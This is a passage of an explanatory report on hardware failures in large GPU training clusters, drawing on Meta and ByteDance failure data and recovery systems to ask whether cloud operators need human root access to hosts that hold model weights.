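# GPU failures and whether cloud operators need root access to the host

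## What fails in a GPU cluster and what repair requires

A GPU cluster is a group of servers that work together on one large computation, such as training an AI model. Their GPUs (graphics processing units) are chips that do many arithmetic operations at once. Developers of large language models run thousands of GPUs for weeks or months to train a single model, and many rent them from cloud providers. At that scale, some component fails every few hours or more often. The operator (the company or staff that run the servers) has long dealt with such failures by having an engineer log in to the affected machine with root access. Root access is full administrative control, enough to read a machine's memory and change its software.

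During training, a server's memory holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, so an engineer who can log in to repair the server can also copy them. Whether a cluster could run reliably without such logins depends on which parts fail and what it takes to restart a job.

### The parts of a GPU server and how they fail

A typical training server contains eight GPUs. Each has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and holds the data the GPU is working on, including its share of the model's weights. NVIDIA's H100, which Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, has 80 GB of HBM. PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection inside computers, joins the GPUs to the main processor, storage drives and network cards. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that PCIe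 is too slow for the traffic between GPUs. Servers therefore add a faster direct link, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Network cards, cables and switches connect the servers to each other.

Each server runs an operating system, normally Linux, with NVIDIA's driver, which programs use to access the GPUs. The host is the physical server and its lowest layer of software. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that reports the server's health and controls its power even when the main system is down.

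Memory faults are the most common in some clusters. Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs a single wrong bit and detects two, and newer GPUs can replace a damaged row of memory with a spare after a reset. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Faults in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) caused 155 of them, more than any other component. NVLink and network links fail because of weak signals, damaged cables or loose connections. A GPU can also drop off the PCIe connection, so that the host no longer detects it. Storage drives fail too, and a firmware bug at Meta put some of them into read-only mode. The operating system's kernel occasionally locks up, which a reboot usually fixes. A dead baseboard management controller (BMC) doesn't necessarily stop training, but the operator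 can no longer control the server's power remotely. A GPU can also produce wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption.

NVIDIA's driver reports many of these faults as Xid errors, numbered messages that it writes to the host's system log. NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* lists a first response for common Xid codes. In this guidance, "draining" a server means giving it no new work and letting its current work finish.

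| Xid | Fault | Recommended first response |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Double-bit memory error | Drain the server and reset the GPU if Xid 63 or 64 follows; otherwise run deeper diagnostics |
| 74 | NVLink error | Decode the message, check or re-seat the link, run diagnostics if the error persists |
| 79 | GPU has fallen off the bus | Drain the server and report the fault to the vendor |
| 94 | Contained memory error | Restart the affected application; reset the GPU or reboot at a convenient time |
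| 95 | Uncontained memory error | Reboot at once, or drain and reset if several workloads share the GPU |

Software can carry out most of these responses, but a person has to re-seat a link. Xid codes are less reliable as a guide to the cause, because the same code can result from a hardware fault, a driver bug or a mistake in the user's own program. NVIDIA says corrupted memory could in theory trigger almost any of them, and advises engineers to treat an Xid as a starting point for investigation.

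### Why one failure stops the whole job

Large training jobs are usually synchronous. In each step, every GPU computes its part of an update to the model, and the GPUs then combine their results in a collective, a communication step in which each one waits for the others. If one GPU fails, thousands of healthy ones sit idle and cannot continue without it. Salpekar and colleagues note that the communication software typically sets the list of members only when the job starts, so all the GPUs have to reconnect and reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The job loses any work done after that checkpoint.

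The mean time between failures (MTBF) of such a job follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each GPU fails on average once every M hours, at a constant rate, and that failures are independent. A job with N GPUs then suffers N/M failures per hour, and any one of them stops it. Hence:

job MTBF ≈ GPU MTBF ÷ number of GPUs

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the example of an H100 that fails once every 50,000 hours, or about six years. At that rate, a job would run for 50 hours between failures on 1,000 GPUs, about three hours on 16,384 GPUs, and 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. The three-hour figure is close to Meta's experience with Llama 3. Duan and colleagues report 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours, although software, network and maintenance problems caused some of them. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, reports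 that measurements also confirm the inverse relationship between the number of GPUs and the time between failures for jobs on more than 32 GPUs.

The assumption that failures are independent is weak, because a failed switch can cut off many servers at once and some machines fail repeatedly. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines a 504-GPU cluster in which one server had NVLink errors twice on the same day, both times within an hour of the start of a training session. Removing such a machine lengthens the job's mean time between failures (MTBF) without making any other GPU more reliable.

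If a job fails every three hours, a ten-minute interruption each time wastes about 6 percent of the time, while an hour of waiting for an engineer to find the fault wastes a third. When failures are frequent, the job therefore has to restart quickly, but operators can repair the broken machine later if another one can take its place.

### Six steps from fault to repair

Fault handling has six steps, which differ in the access they need. The table lists them for a tenant, a customer whose workload runs on rented servers.

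| Step | Data or privilege needed | Must the tenant's data be on the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Driver messages, sensor readings, error counters | Yes, because the job is running, but nobody has to read it |
| Locate | Progress records from the communication software on every GPU | Yes, on the same terms |
| Evict | Control of the scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs | No |
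| Replace | A working spare and access to the checkpoint | Only on the spare |
| Find the cause | System logs; root for the deepest hardware tests | Usually not, except for faults that appear only under the real workload |
| Repair | Root for resets and some software changes; physical access for parts | No |

Many operators detect failures with NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which reads health data while a job runs and can also run active tests on idle GPUs. NVIDIA's *Diagnostics* warns that a server with a clean monitoring record may still fail an active test. Monitoring needs limited privilege. According to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, an older manual, DCGM can run under an ordinary account, though functions such as changing a GPU's configuration require root.

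Locating the fault is harder, since a stalled collective looks much the same from every server. Xid messages identified both the server and the moment of failure in only 10 of the 21 failures that *From Detection to Recovery* covers. To find the faulty GPU, Meta's engineers use records of which GPUs have joined each collective. Their software builds a graph of which GPU is waiting for which, and the GPU at the end of the chain is probably the faulty one. The records take up less than 1 MB per GPU and describe the progress of communication, so no one has to inspect the model.

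Eviction removes the suspect machine from the job. An operator that keeps hot spares (tested, idle machines) can substitute one within minutes. DCGM's quick test suite checks that a machine is ready before it accepts work. The long suite takes about 30 minutes and can run while a spare is idle. The restarted job loads its state from the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is stored on other machines, the evicted server holds nothing the job still needs, and the operator can erase the server before anyone examines it.

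Erasing data by rebooting can destroy the conditions that produced the fault. Logs preserve some of the evidence if a program exports them before the reboot. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* tells users to keep the complete message, the surrounding log entries, the GPU model and the driver version. Keeping these doesn't require a copy of the model weights.

Finding the cause of a failure can require root access. NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), a deeper hardware test than DCGM's ordinary ones, must run as root. Resetting a GPU also requires root. But NVIDIA's *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) Plugin* forbids running EUD on GPUs that serve ordinary workloads, and a reset works only when no application is using the GPU, so the tenant's job must already be off the GPU before an operator uses either tool.

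A debugger, by contrast, attaches to a running program and can read its memory. NVIDIA recommends using one when an application crashes, and tenants can usually do this themselves in their own software environment. Hardware faults are harder to diagnose when they appear only in the tenant's workload and no standard test reproduces them. Salpekar and colleagues report that numerical errors and silent data corruption often needed manual investigation, which took several hours to several days. Such cases are the best argument for in-place debugging, in which a person logs in to the production machine where the fault occurred.

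Repair can be slow without holding up training. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, a 2025 paper on limiting the damage from GPU failures, assumes in its simulation that recovery takes three hours for software faults and three or five days for hardware faults. It adds that the hardware figure may be too low for parts in high demand. A job that fails every three hours could not wait days for each repair. When a GPU goes back to the manufacturer, part of the diagnosis happens there. NVIDIA's guide to returns, *RMA Process*, describes how NVIDIA tries to reproduce the failure and find its root cause from the returned product and the customer's logs.

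A job can sometimes keep running after a network link fails, even if a person still has to fix the link. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library in Large-scale GPU Training* (2025) found that link failures requiring manual intervention were becoming more frequent in a cluster of 24,000 GPUs. The library it describes switches traffic to a backup connection, so training continues at nearly full speed while the link is down.

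### Why root on the host exposes the weights

GPUs compute on unencrypted numbers. A person with root on the host can read the memory of any running program, load a modified driver that copies data out of the GPU, or take checkpoint files from a local drive. Control of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and separates them from each other, gives equivalent power because the hypervisor assigns memory to each virtual machine and can read it. File permissions set by the tenant don't stop someone who controls the host or hypervisor.

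One server may hold only part of a large model. The biggest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 GB at two bytes each, while eight H100s have 640 GB of GPU memory. The split is a modest obstacle to operator staff obtaining the whole model, because they normally have the same access to every server in the cluster. A single host may also hold the credentials the job uses to fetch its full checkpoint.

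The research organization RAND (2024) studied how AI developers can protect their weights and treated this kind of access as a central problem. It defined five security levels. Level 3, the first to cover malicious insiders, lets authorized people use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A root login on the host would bypass that software. Level 4 adds confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep the host's operator from reading a workload's memory. Level 5 strongly prioritizes security over keeping systems running, even if that means refusing to connect an outside device to an isolated network to debug a critical production fault. RAND also lists vendors with access to an organization's systems, such as outside specialists who help configure servers, as a separate route of attack. A cloud operator with root is in much the same position. However, the experts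 RAND interviewed disagreed about what the upper levels require, most sharply about measures that reduce productivity.

### A program, a person and a technician

Discussions of "operator access" often conflate three kinds of access that carry different risks. A program with root privileges performs the actions its developers wrote into it. For example, DCGM's service can run under an ordinary account and still launch EUD as root, after checking the EUD file's ownership and permissions, and no human needs a login for this. A person with a root shell can run any command, including one that reads the model weights. A technician who swaps a GPU or a cable needs to enter the building but may have no account on the machine.

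When a GPU falls off the bus (Xid 79), the repair can involve software, an engineer and a technician. Software drains the server and collects the evidence. NVIDIA's *Working with Xid Errors* specifies that the collection script must run as root, but the script produces a single compressed file that an engineer can study elsewhere. A technician then replaces the card. fal, a company that rents out GPU capacity, describes a similar division of work in its *GPU Health* documentation. Automated software drains, restarts, resets and stress-tests machines, and data centers replace the GPUs that fail. There is reason to open a root shell only when a fault is unexplained.

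These boundaries can fail. Whoever can replace a privileged program can change what it does, so control over software updates may amount to root access. DCGM passes extra arguments to EUD without defining them, so an operator who wanted a narrow tool would have to restrict those arguments. A technician could also take a storage drive that still contains readable checkpoint data if the tenant hadn't encrypted it.

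### Who holds root under different rental arrangements

On bare metal, the customer rents a whole physical server with no provider-run virtualization layer beneath the operating system. The customer normally has root on the host, can read every Xid message and can reset a single GPU. The provider typically keeps control of the BMC and the surrounding network, and sometimes has an account or a monitoring program on the machine. Even without an account, the provider can use the BMC to restart the server from a different operating system. This interrupts the job and clears most of the memory, but it lets the provider read any unencrypted drives.

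A tenant who rents a virtual machine has root inside it, while the provider keeps root on the host underneath. The tenant can still handle many faults from inside the virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* has customers install the NVIDIA driver themselves, look for Xid messages in the virtual machine's log and run DCGM tests there. On recent GPUs, a tenant can reset the GPU only if the hypervisor permits it, and otherwise has to restart the virtual machine. Some other problems are not visible to the tenant at all. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), which draws on two years of managing GPU fleets at NVIDIA, names "invisible" states of the underlying systems as one of the main difficulties of renting more than 10,000 GPUs.

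In a managed cluster, the provider also runs the scheduler and the recovery software. Google Cloud offers one that automatically replaces faulty machines and writes each recovery action to the customer's logs. If the automation misses a fault, the customer can delete the machine or report its physical host as faulty through an API, one machine at a time. The customer gives up direct control and depends on what the provider chooses to reveal. NVIDIA acknowledges that most health checks and system logs in its DGX Cloud service are opaque to users, and argues that manual intervention becomes impractical as jobs grow.

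In the last two arrangements, the operator normally has root on the host whether or not a particular repair requires it. NVIDIA's Xid catalog lists the actions a tenant can take and refers the tenant to support for those that need access only the provider has. It doesn't specify whether a program, a technician or a person with a root shell carries out those actions for the provider. The first remaining question is whether failures in a large cluster are so frequent that a person must have root on the host to keep training going. The second is how much training time the operator would lose if no person had root, how many faults would go unexplained, and how much harder it would be to prevent the next failure.

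## Meta's training runs from 16,000 to 100,000 GPUs

Meta has published failure data from training jobs on about 16,000, 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs. It owns the clusters and trains its own models on them, making it both operator and tenant, and its engineers had access to the servers throughout. The data show how often failures required human labor, but not what Meta would have lost if nobody had been able to log in.

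### Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, covers 54 days of training the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of these interruptions, either for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or to change the configuration or dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

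Over the 54 days (1,296 hours), an unexpected interruption occurred every 3.1 hours on average. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives 2.7 hours, probably because it also counts planned interruptions. With all 16,384 GPUs in use, the job ran for 21.2 million GPU-hours, or one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours.

Effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a job makes useful progress, stayed above 90 percent. The job therefore lost at most 130 hours, or less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. That time included detecting the fault, finding the machine, restarting the job and repeating any work since the last checkpoint. Restarting alone can take up much of it. At a large cloud provider with similar automation, restarting an 8,192-GPU job took 6.5 minutes, according to figures Lao and colleagues obtained. This left too little time for an engineer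 to routinely log in and investigate before training resumed.

Meta counted only three interruptions that required significant manual intervention, or one every 18 days, and automation handled the rest. The paper doesn't define "significant" or describe what the engineers did, so it is unclear whether they needed root. The count also leaves out human work on problems that never stopped the job. For example, a GPU that runs slowly without failing can hold back thousands of others. To find such GPUs, Meta's software ranked the most suspicious communications between GPUs, and engineers investigated the top few.

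Engineers could gather much of their evidence remotely. A recorder in the communication software logged every collective operation and saved its data automatically when one timed out. Engineers could also turn on more detailed tracing through a configuration change, without restarting the job.

### What failed on 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues report that a later job with about 32,000 GPUs achieved 95 to 97 percent effective training time. The table compares its 678 unexpected interruptions with the 419 from Llama 3. A dash means Meta did not list the category separately.

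| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| PCIe device | – | 122 (18%) |
| Communication timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Faulty GPU or GPU compute | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Operating system kernel fault | – | 39 (6%) |
| System reboot | – | 38 (6%) |
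| Numerical error or silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Storage drive | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 (5%) | 8 (1%) |
| Other or unknown | 43 (10%) | 12 (2%) |

The later job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. At eight GPUs per server, the later job was interrupted about every 2.5 hours, an interval only slightly shorter than Llama 3's even though the job used twice as many GPUs. Recovery took 3 to 5 percent of the job's time, or about five to eight minutes per interruption.

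GPU compute faults had been the most common cause of interruptions in the earlier version of the job. Salpekar and colleagues credit their decline to work on specific failure modes and to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Memory (HBM) faults then became the largest category, but they did not become more frequent per GPU. If the rate of 2.3 covers all the interruptions in the table, HBM faults fell from 3.4 to 2.7 per million GPU-hours, while GPU compute faults fell from 7.0 to 0.9. PCIe faults increased from a negligible level to about 2.2 per million GPU-hours. Some came from the firmware bug in storage drives, and others from GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors, parity mismatches or unusually many correctable errors.

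Automation detected and removed the servers with PCIe faults, and it also handled kernel faults. The main exception was the 37 numerical interruptions, which engineers traced to seven hosts, often by hand. The paper gives no total for manual interventions, so they can't be compared directly with the three in Llama 3's training.

Communication timeouts are harder to interpret because they are only a symptom. A GPU reports one when a collective operation hasn't finished within several minutes. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* that the GPU reporting the timeout may be healthy. Another GPU may have failed or may still be waiting for training data. Restarting the job can clear a timeout without revealing its cause, so the fault may return.

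### Finding the machine behind a hang

A large job divides its GPUs into groups. One group may share the work on a single layer of the model, while another combines updates from different batches of data. Each GPU belongs to several groups, and each group runs its own collectives, so one stuck collective soon blocks others and GPUs all over the cluster report errors.

Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, write that engineers at Meta could spend hours or even days finding the faulty machine by hand, during which further failures might occur. They consider manual troubleshooting impractical beyond several thousand GPUs. Meta's automated tool works backward from the blocked collectives to the machine that blocked them:

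1. Every 5 to 20 seconds, the tool collects data from all GPUs on which collectives have started, finished or are still pending.
2. If the job has hung, the tool builds a wait-for graph of collectives. Suppose that a GPU is running collective A while B and C are pending. The tool then marks B and C as waiting for A.
3. The tool follows these links until it reaches a collective that isn't waiting for any other. This is where the hang began.
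4. For that collective, the tool builds a second wait-for graph, this time of GPUs. It distinguishes GPUs that never joined the collective from those that joined but made no progress.
5. The GPU at the end of this graph is the one that the whole job is waiting for, and the tool names its server.

The full analysis takes less than five seconds, even for jobs on 32,000 GPUs or more. Si and colleagues describe what appears to be the same tool and state its two assumptions. The first is that the job has been stuck long enough for every collective that could finish to have finished. The second is that any collective that hasn't started on a GPU is waiting, directly or indirectly, for the one running on that GPU.

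For jobs that slow down without stopping, the tool adds up the time each GPU spends in collectives. The GPU with the lowest total is usually the one causing the slowdown, because it joins each collective last and so spends the least time waiting for the others.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by injecting about 1,500 failures into dozens of training jobs over several days. The tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. In the other 2.2 percent, it returned a small set of candidates that included the right server, usually because the data did not show whether the sender or the receiver had failed. An operator with enough spares could evict all the candidates and test them later. However, each job used only hundreds of GPUs. Every injected failure also caused a hang, so the test did not cover faults that corrupt the model while training continues.

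Si and colleagues also give two examples from real use. In the first, a job on 8,000 GPUs kept restarting, and engineers could not tell why from its error logs. The tool found the first collective to fail and then the first host to stop sending data. One of that host's network cards had malfunctioned, so the operations team isolated the host and ran the job on healthy machines. In the second, all but one GPU in a group had entered a collective. The developer checked the model's code and found a bug that made the missing GPU hang. Replacing the server would not have helped, because fixing the bug required access to the code rather than the host.

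The tracing data come from Meta's communication library, which runs as part of the training job. On a rented cluster, a tenant could in principle run such a tool and send the provider only the name of the suspect server, so the provider would not need root on the host to locate the fault.

### Automated maintenance and repair

Servers also need new drivers and firmware, and installing them normally requires root. Meta (2024) describes a system that installs them with little routine human involvement. It covers more than 30 kinds of maintenance and 50 components, and performs thousands of disruptive tasks on AI hosts every day.

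Meta upgrades its servers with a "maintenance train." Software takes a small group of servers out of production, installs all pending upgrades, checks the machines and returns them before moving on to the next group, so the rest of the cluster remains available. Servers in one job may briefly run different versions of low-level software, but the job's own software stays identical on all of them.

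A program called OpsPlanner coordinates the work and handles about a million operations a day. It prevents conflicting operations from running at once and ensures that a host has the right upgrades before it returns to service. Maintenance stops automatically if too few spare machines remain, and the system withdraws upgrades that fail. OpsPlanner also has a procedure for escalating problems. The system greatly reduces the need for root shells.

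Meta's research clusters use automated checks to decide which machines need repair. Kokolis and colleagues studied two of these clusters, with 24,000 older A100 GPUs in total, over 11 months. Health checks run on each server every five minutes. After a serious failure, such as an inaccessible GPU, the scheduler removes the server at once and restarts its jobs elsewhere. After a less serious one, it waits for the current job to end before removing the server. The checks overlap because single signals are unreliable. On the larger cluster, 57 percent of PCIe failures occurred without the corresponding Xid error.

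Some servers passed these checks but repeatedly caused jobs to fail. Researchers had been excluding suspect servers by hand, but their choices did not correlate strongly with failures. Kokolis and colleagues built a detector that uses each server's history, including its Xid errors, repair tickets and failed jobs. It identified 40 faulty servers with more than 85 percent accuracy. After Meta introduced it, the share of large jobs that failed fell from 14 to 4 percent.

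People still have to repair some failed servers after they are removed from the job. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulator that researchers at Meta helped to build, models repair in two stages. A failed server first goes through automated tests and repairs. If these don't solve the problem, it goes to manual repair, which covers more kinds of fault but takes much longer. The simulator's example values, which are not Meta's real figures, are 30 minutes for automated repair and three days for manual repair. Either stage can return a server that is still faulty. Slow manual repair matters mainly if the cluster runs out of spare servers.

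### Restarting one replica on 100,000 GPUs

With 32,000 GPUs, Meta could still stop the whole job after a failure and restart it from a checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues found this approach unworkable at 100,000 GPUs, because failures come more often and each restart takes longer. Requesting a full new set of machines can take five minutes, though hot spares avoid most of that delay. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs takes 17 seconds, but reconnecting 98,000 takes about 200 seconds. The servers also have to start the training software, run health checks and load the checkpoint. The first training step then takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, partly because the software has to compile code and load data.

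Altogether, recovery takes up to 10 minutes. With one failure every 18 minutes, the job trains for only the remaining eight:

(18 − 10) ÷ 18 ≈ 44 percent effective training time

Even this estimate is optimistic, since it ignores the work the job must repeat after returning to a checkpoint. Engineers spend none of the 10 minutes on diagnosis, so giving staff root access would do little to shorten them.

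Meta's solution is to restart only part of the job. It divides the GPUs into replicas, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. After each step, the replicas combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how the weights should change. When a GPU fails, recovery proceeds as follows:

1. The healthy replicas notice that the exchange of gradients has stalled. The time limit is 60 seconds.
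2. They reconnect without the failed replica and repeat the interrupted step if necessary.
3. They continue training while the failed replica receives a replacement machine and restarts.
4. The restarted replica copies the current model from a healthy one. It contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress, after which all replicas have the same weights again.

The last step sends model weights from healthy servers to the replacement server, which therefore needs the same protection as the server it replaces.

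Salpekar and colleagues tested the method on about 98,000 H100s in four data center buildings, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. Their estimate assumes that each failure stops all training for three minutes. For another seven minutes, 11 of the 12 replicas train, and for the last eight minutes all of them do:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80 percent effective training time

The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, but only 11/12 produces the 80 percent it reports. That estimate is also somewhat higher than the test supports. Training stopped for about three minutes when the researchers shut down a replica, and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Counting both delays gives about 72 percent. The researchers traced 90 seconds of the first delay to a bug and to a feature that smooths changes in power use. They had since found solutions to both, which would bring the total delay close to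 three minutes, but had not yet repeated the test at full scale.

Training with a missing replica could also affect the model's quality, because some steps use less data. Salpekar and colleagues examined this on 256 GPUs with much smaller models and found temporary fluctuations but no meaningful difference by the end of training.

### How often would 100,000 GPUs fail?

The 18-minute interval doesn't fit the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues report for 32,000 GPUs. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes. The table converts Meta's published rates to the same units, assuming eight GPUs per server.

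| Source of the rate | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | GPU-hours per failure | Interval on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (unexpected interruptions) | 3.8 | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Larger research cluster | 6.5 | 29,500 | 18 minutes |
| Smaller research cluster | 2.3 | 82,100 | 49 minutes |
| Job on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 83,500 | 50 minutes |
| Figure for 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 30,000 | 18 minutes |

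Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in their introduction but attribute it to production data later in the paper. It matches the rate that Kokolis and colleagues measured on the larger research cluster, so Meta may have extrapolated from that rate, but the 2026 paper doesn't cite that study. The difference may also be real, since a job spread over several buildings depends on more network equipment, and a new cluster may have faults that engineers haven't yet eliminated. On the larger research cluster alone, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day.

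The case for replica-level recovery depends on which failure rate is used. With one failure every 50 minutes, restarting the whole job would already allow 80 percent effective training time, and restarting a single replica would raise this to about 93 percent. The rate matters less to the case for in-place debugging, because at either rate the job would spend more time waiting than training if an engineer needed an hour to diagnose each fault before training could resume.

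## ByteDance's system that removes suspect machines before diagnosing them

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trains its own language models on clusters of around 10,000 GPUs. In 2023 its engineers still looked for faulty machines largely by hand. Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024) report in *Minder* that the search took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days. Engineers read system logs and ran standard Linux monitoring commands, while the network, storage and hardware teams each checked their own part. In one case, a job on 128 machines ran slowly for 40 minutes before engineers found the one with a degraded PCIe connection.

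ByteDance first automated the search for faulty machines with Minder, which compares readings such as processor use and network traffic across machines and flags any machine that differs from the others for long enough. It takes 3.6 seconds on average, and about 90 percent of its alarms are correct. A later system, ByteRobust, often removes suspect machines without looking for the exact one at fault.

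*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust after more than a year of use. Its main rule is to isolate suspect machines quickly and find the exact cause later. Diagnosing first can be very slow. *L4* (2025) examined 428 failure reports from a different training platform and found that diagnosis took 34.7 hours on average. Like Meta, ByteDance is both operator and tenant, so its engineers did not need to separate the two roles.

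### Incidents in 778,135 jobs

Wan and colleagues recorded the incidents in all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs over three months. They call a failure explicit if an error message or exit code clearly indicates the fault, and implicit if the job merely hangs, slows down or produces strange results. Manual restarts are deliberate stops to change the code or data.

| Category | Symptom | Incidents | Share |
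|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Error from CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming software | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Explicit | Main processor overloaded | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| Explicit | Main memory exhausted | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Explicit | Insufficient disk space | 2,755 | 5.0% |
| Explicit | File system error | 2,280 | 4.1% |
| Explicit | InfiniBand network error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Explicit | Container error | 781 | 1.4% |
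| Explicit | Operating system kernel panic | 203 | 0.4% |
| Explicit | GPU memory error | 188 | 0.3% |
| Explicit | External service error | 128 | 0.2% |
| Explicit | GPU unavailable | 76 | 0.1% |
| Explicit | Disk fault | 47 | 0.1% |
| Implicit | Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Implicit | Slowdown | 442 | 0.8% |
| Implicit | Invalid numbers in the results (NaN) | 148 | 0.3% |
| Manual restart | Change to code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

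The table's rows add up to 39,687 explicit failures, 6,096 implicit failures and 9,582 manual restarts. The paper's text gives lower totals of 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures. The implicit total matches the table if the 148 NaN cases are left out, but the paper doesn't explain the lower explicit total.

There were only seven incidents per 100 jobs, so most of the jobs must have been small or short. Many incidents, such as full disks, were unrelated to broken GPUs. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often hardware stops a large training run.

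It also lists symptoms, which can have several causes. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of some of them in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs over one month. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from user code and 21 from the infrastructure. User code caused 5 job hangs, and the infrastructure caused 21. Replacing a machine would not have fixed most of the memory errors, so ByteRobust also needs ways to deal with bad code and with faults that go away on their own.

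### From the first warning to a restart

An agent program runs alongside the job on every machine, and a controller outside the job decides what to do. The usual sequence is:

1. The agent checks the machine every few seconds. It can detect a kernel fault within 2 seconds, a lost GPU within 10 and a crashed network card within 30. Without these checks, the job would typically wait at least ten minutes for a software timeout.
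2. If the fault clearly belongs to one machine, such as a missing GPU or a broken disk, the controller stops the job and evicts that machine without further tests.
3. If the fault is in the network, the controller waits for repeated alerts before evicting anything.
4. If the job crashes or produces invalid numbers without an obvious culprit, the controller pauses training and tests the machines. It evicts any that fail and blocks their network addresses.
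5. If every machine passes, the controller restarts the job on the same machines, on the theory that the fault was temporary.
6. If the job fails again, the controller restores an earlier version of the training code. When this works, the responsible team examines the new code while training continues.
7. As a last resort, ByteRobust replays the job on subsets of the machines to find one that misbehaves.

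For some symptoms, the system skips part of the sequence. It goes straight to a code rollback when a programming error can be traced in the logs to a particular module, and it responds to a hang by comparing what each machine is doing.

The tests in step 4 depend on the error. After a communication error, the software first runs EUD, NVIDIA's deeper hardware test, on the GPUs. It then measures the connections between GPUs inside each machine, and finally has neighboring machines exchange data. The job is stopped during these tests, so they reduce effective training time.

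The system is slower to remove a machine for a network fault because optical links often "flap", or drop out briefly and come back. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry projection that an optical transceiver flaps once every 300,000 hours but fails permanently only once every 10 million hours. At those rates, a cluster with 100,000 transceivers would have a flap every three hours and a permanent failure about every four days. The rates are projected, not measured, but if their ratio is roughly right, an operator that evicted a machine after every flap would mostly be removing working hardware.

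ByteRobust's threshold is typically two alerts within five minutes. For an unresponsive switch, this means two failed checks in a row, which raises the detection time from 30 to 60 seconds. If a flap stops the job anyway, the machines usually pass the later tests and the job restarts without replacing any of them.

### Evicting a whole group on the evidence of stack traces

When a job hangs, the controller has no error message to act on, so ByteRobust compares stack traces, which list the functions a program is in the middle of running and so show where it is stuck. It does this when, for example, the job has sent no network traffic for ten minutes.

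Wan and colleagues illustrate the method with a job on 16 machines, numbered 0 to 15 and divided into four pipeline groups of four. Each machine in a group holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. The job hangs during the backward pass, the stage of a training step that computes how the weights should change.

1. The tracer finds all the training processes on each machine, including those that load data or save checkpoints, and captures their stack traces.
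2. The analyzer groups matching traces. Machines 0 to 11 have finished the backward pass and are waiting to combine their results with the others. They form the largest group, so the analyzer classifies them as healthy.
3. The other four machines have different traces. Machine 15 is stuck in a collective, machine 14 is trying to send data, and machines 12 and 13 are waiting to receive it.
4. The analyzer looks for a group that contains all the outliers. Machines 12 to 15 form one pipeline group.
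5. The controller evicts all four machines and restarts the job with replacements.

An engineer might suspect machine 15, since its neighbors seem to be waiting for data that depends on it. Confirming this would take time, and the other 12 machines would sit idle meanwhile. Wan and colleagues use the term "over-eviction" for deliberately removing extra machines. When a job slows down without stopping, ByteRobust compares traces five times at ten-second intervals and evicts the group that most often had the most outliers.

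The method works only if most healthy machines have the same stack trace and the faulty ones look different. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, notes that synchronization can make healthy and faulty machines stall in the same way, so logs and traces may show only that the job has stopped. SCOUT compares GPUs that do the same part of the work in different copies of the model and flags any that differ from a strict majority. It needs at least three such GPUs to identify a single suspect, because with two it can detect only that they differ. If all of them stopped at the same point, SCOUT also leaves the cause to further hardware or network tests.

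More precise tools such as SCOUT, or Meta's tool for locating hangs, could spare many of the healthy machines that ByteRobust evicts.

### How many spares to keep

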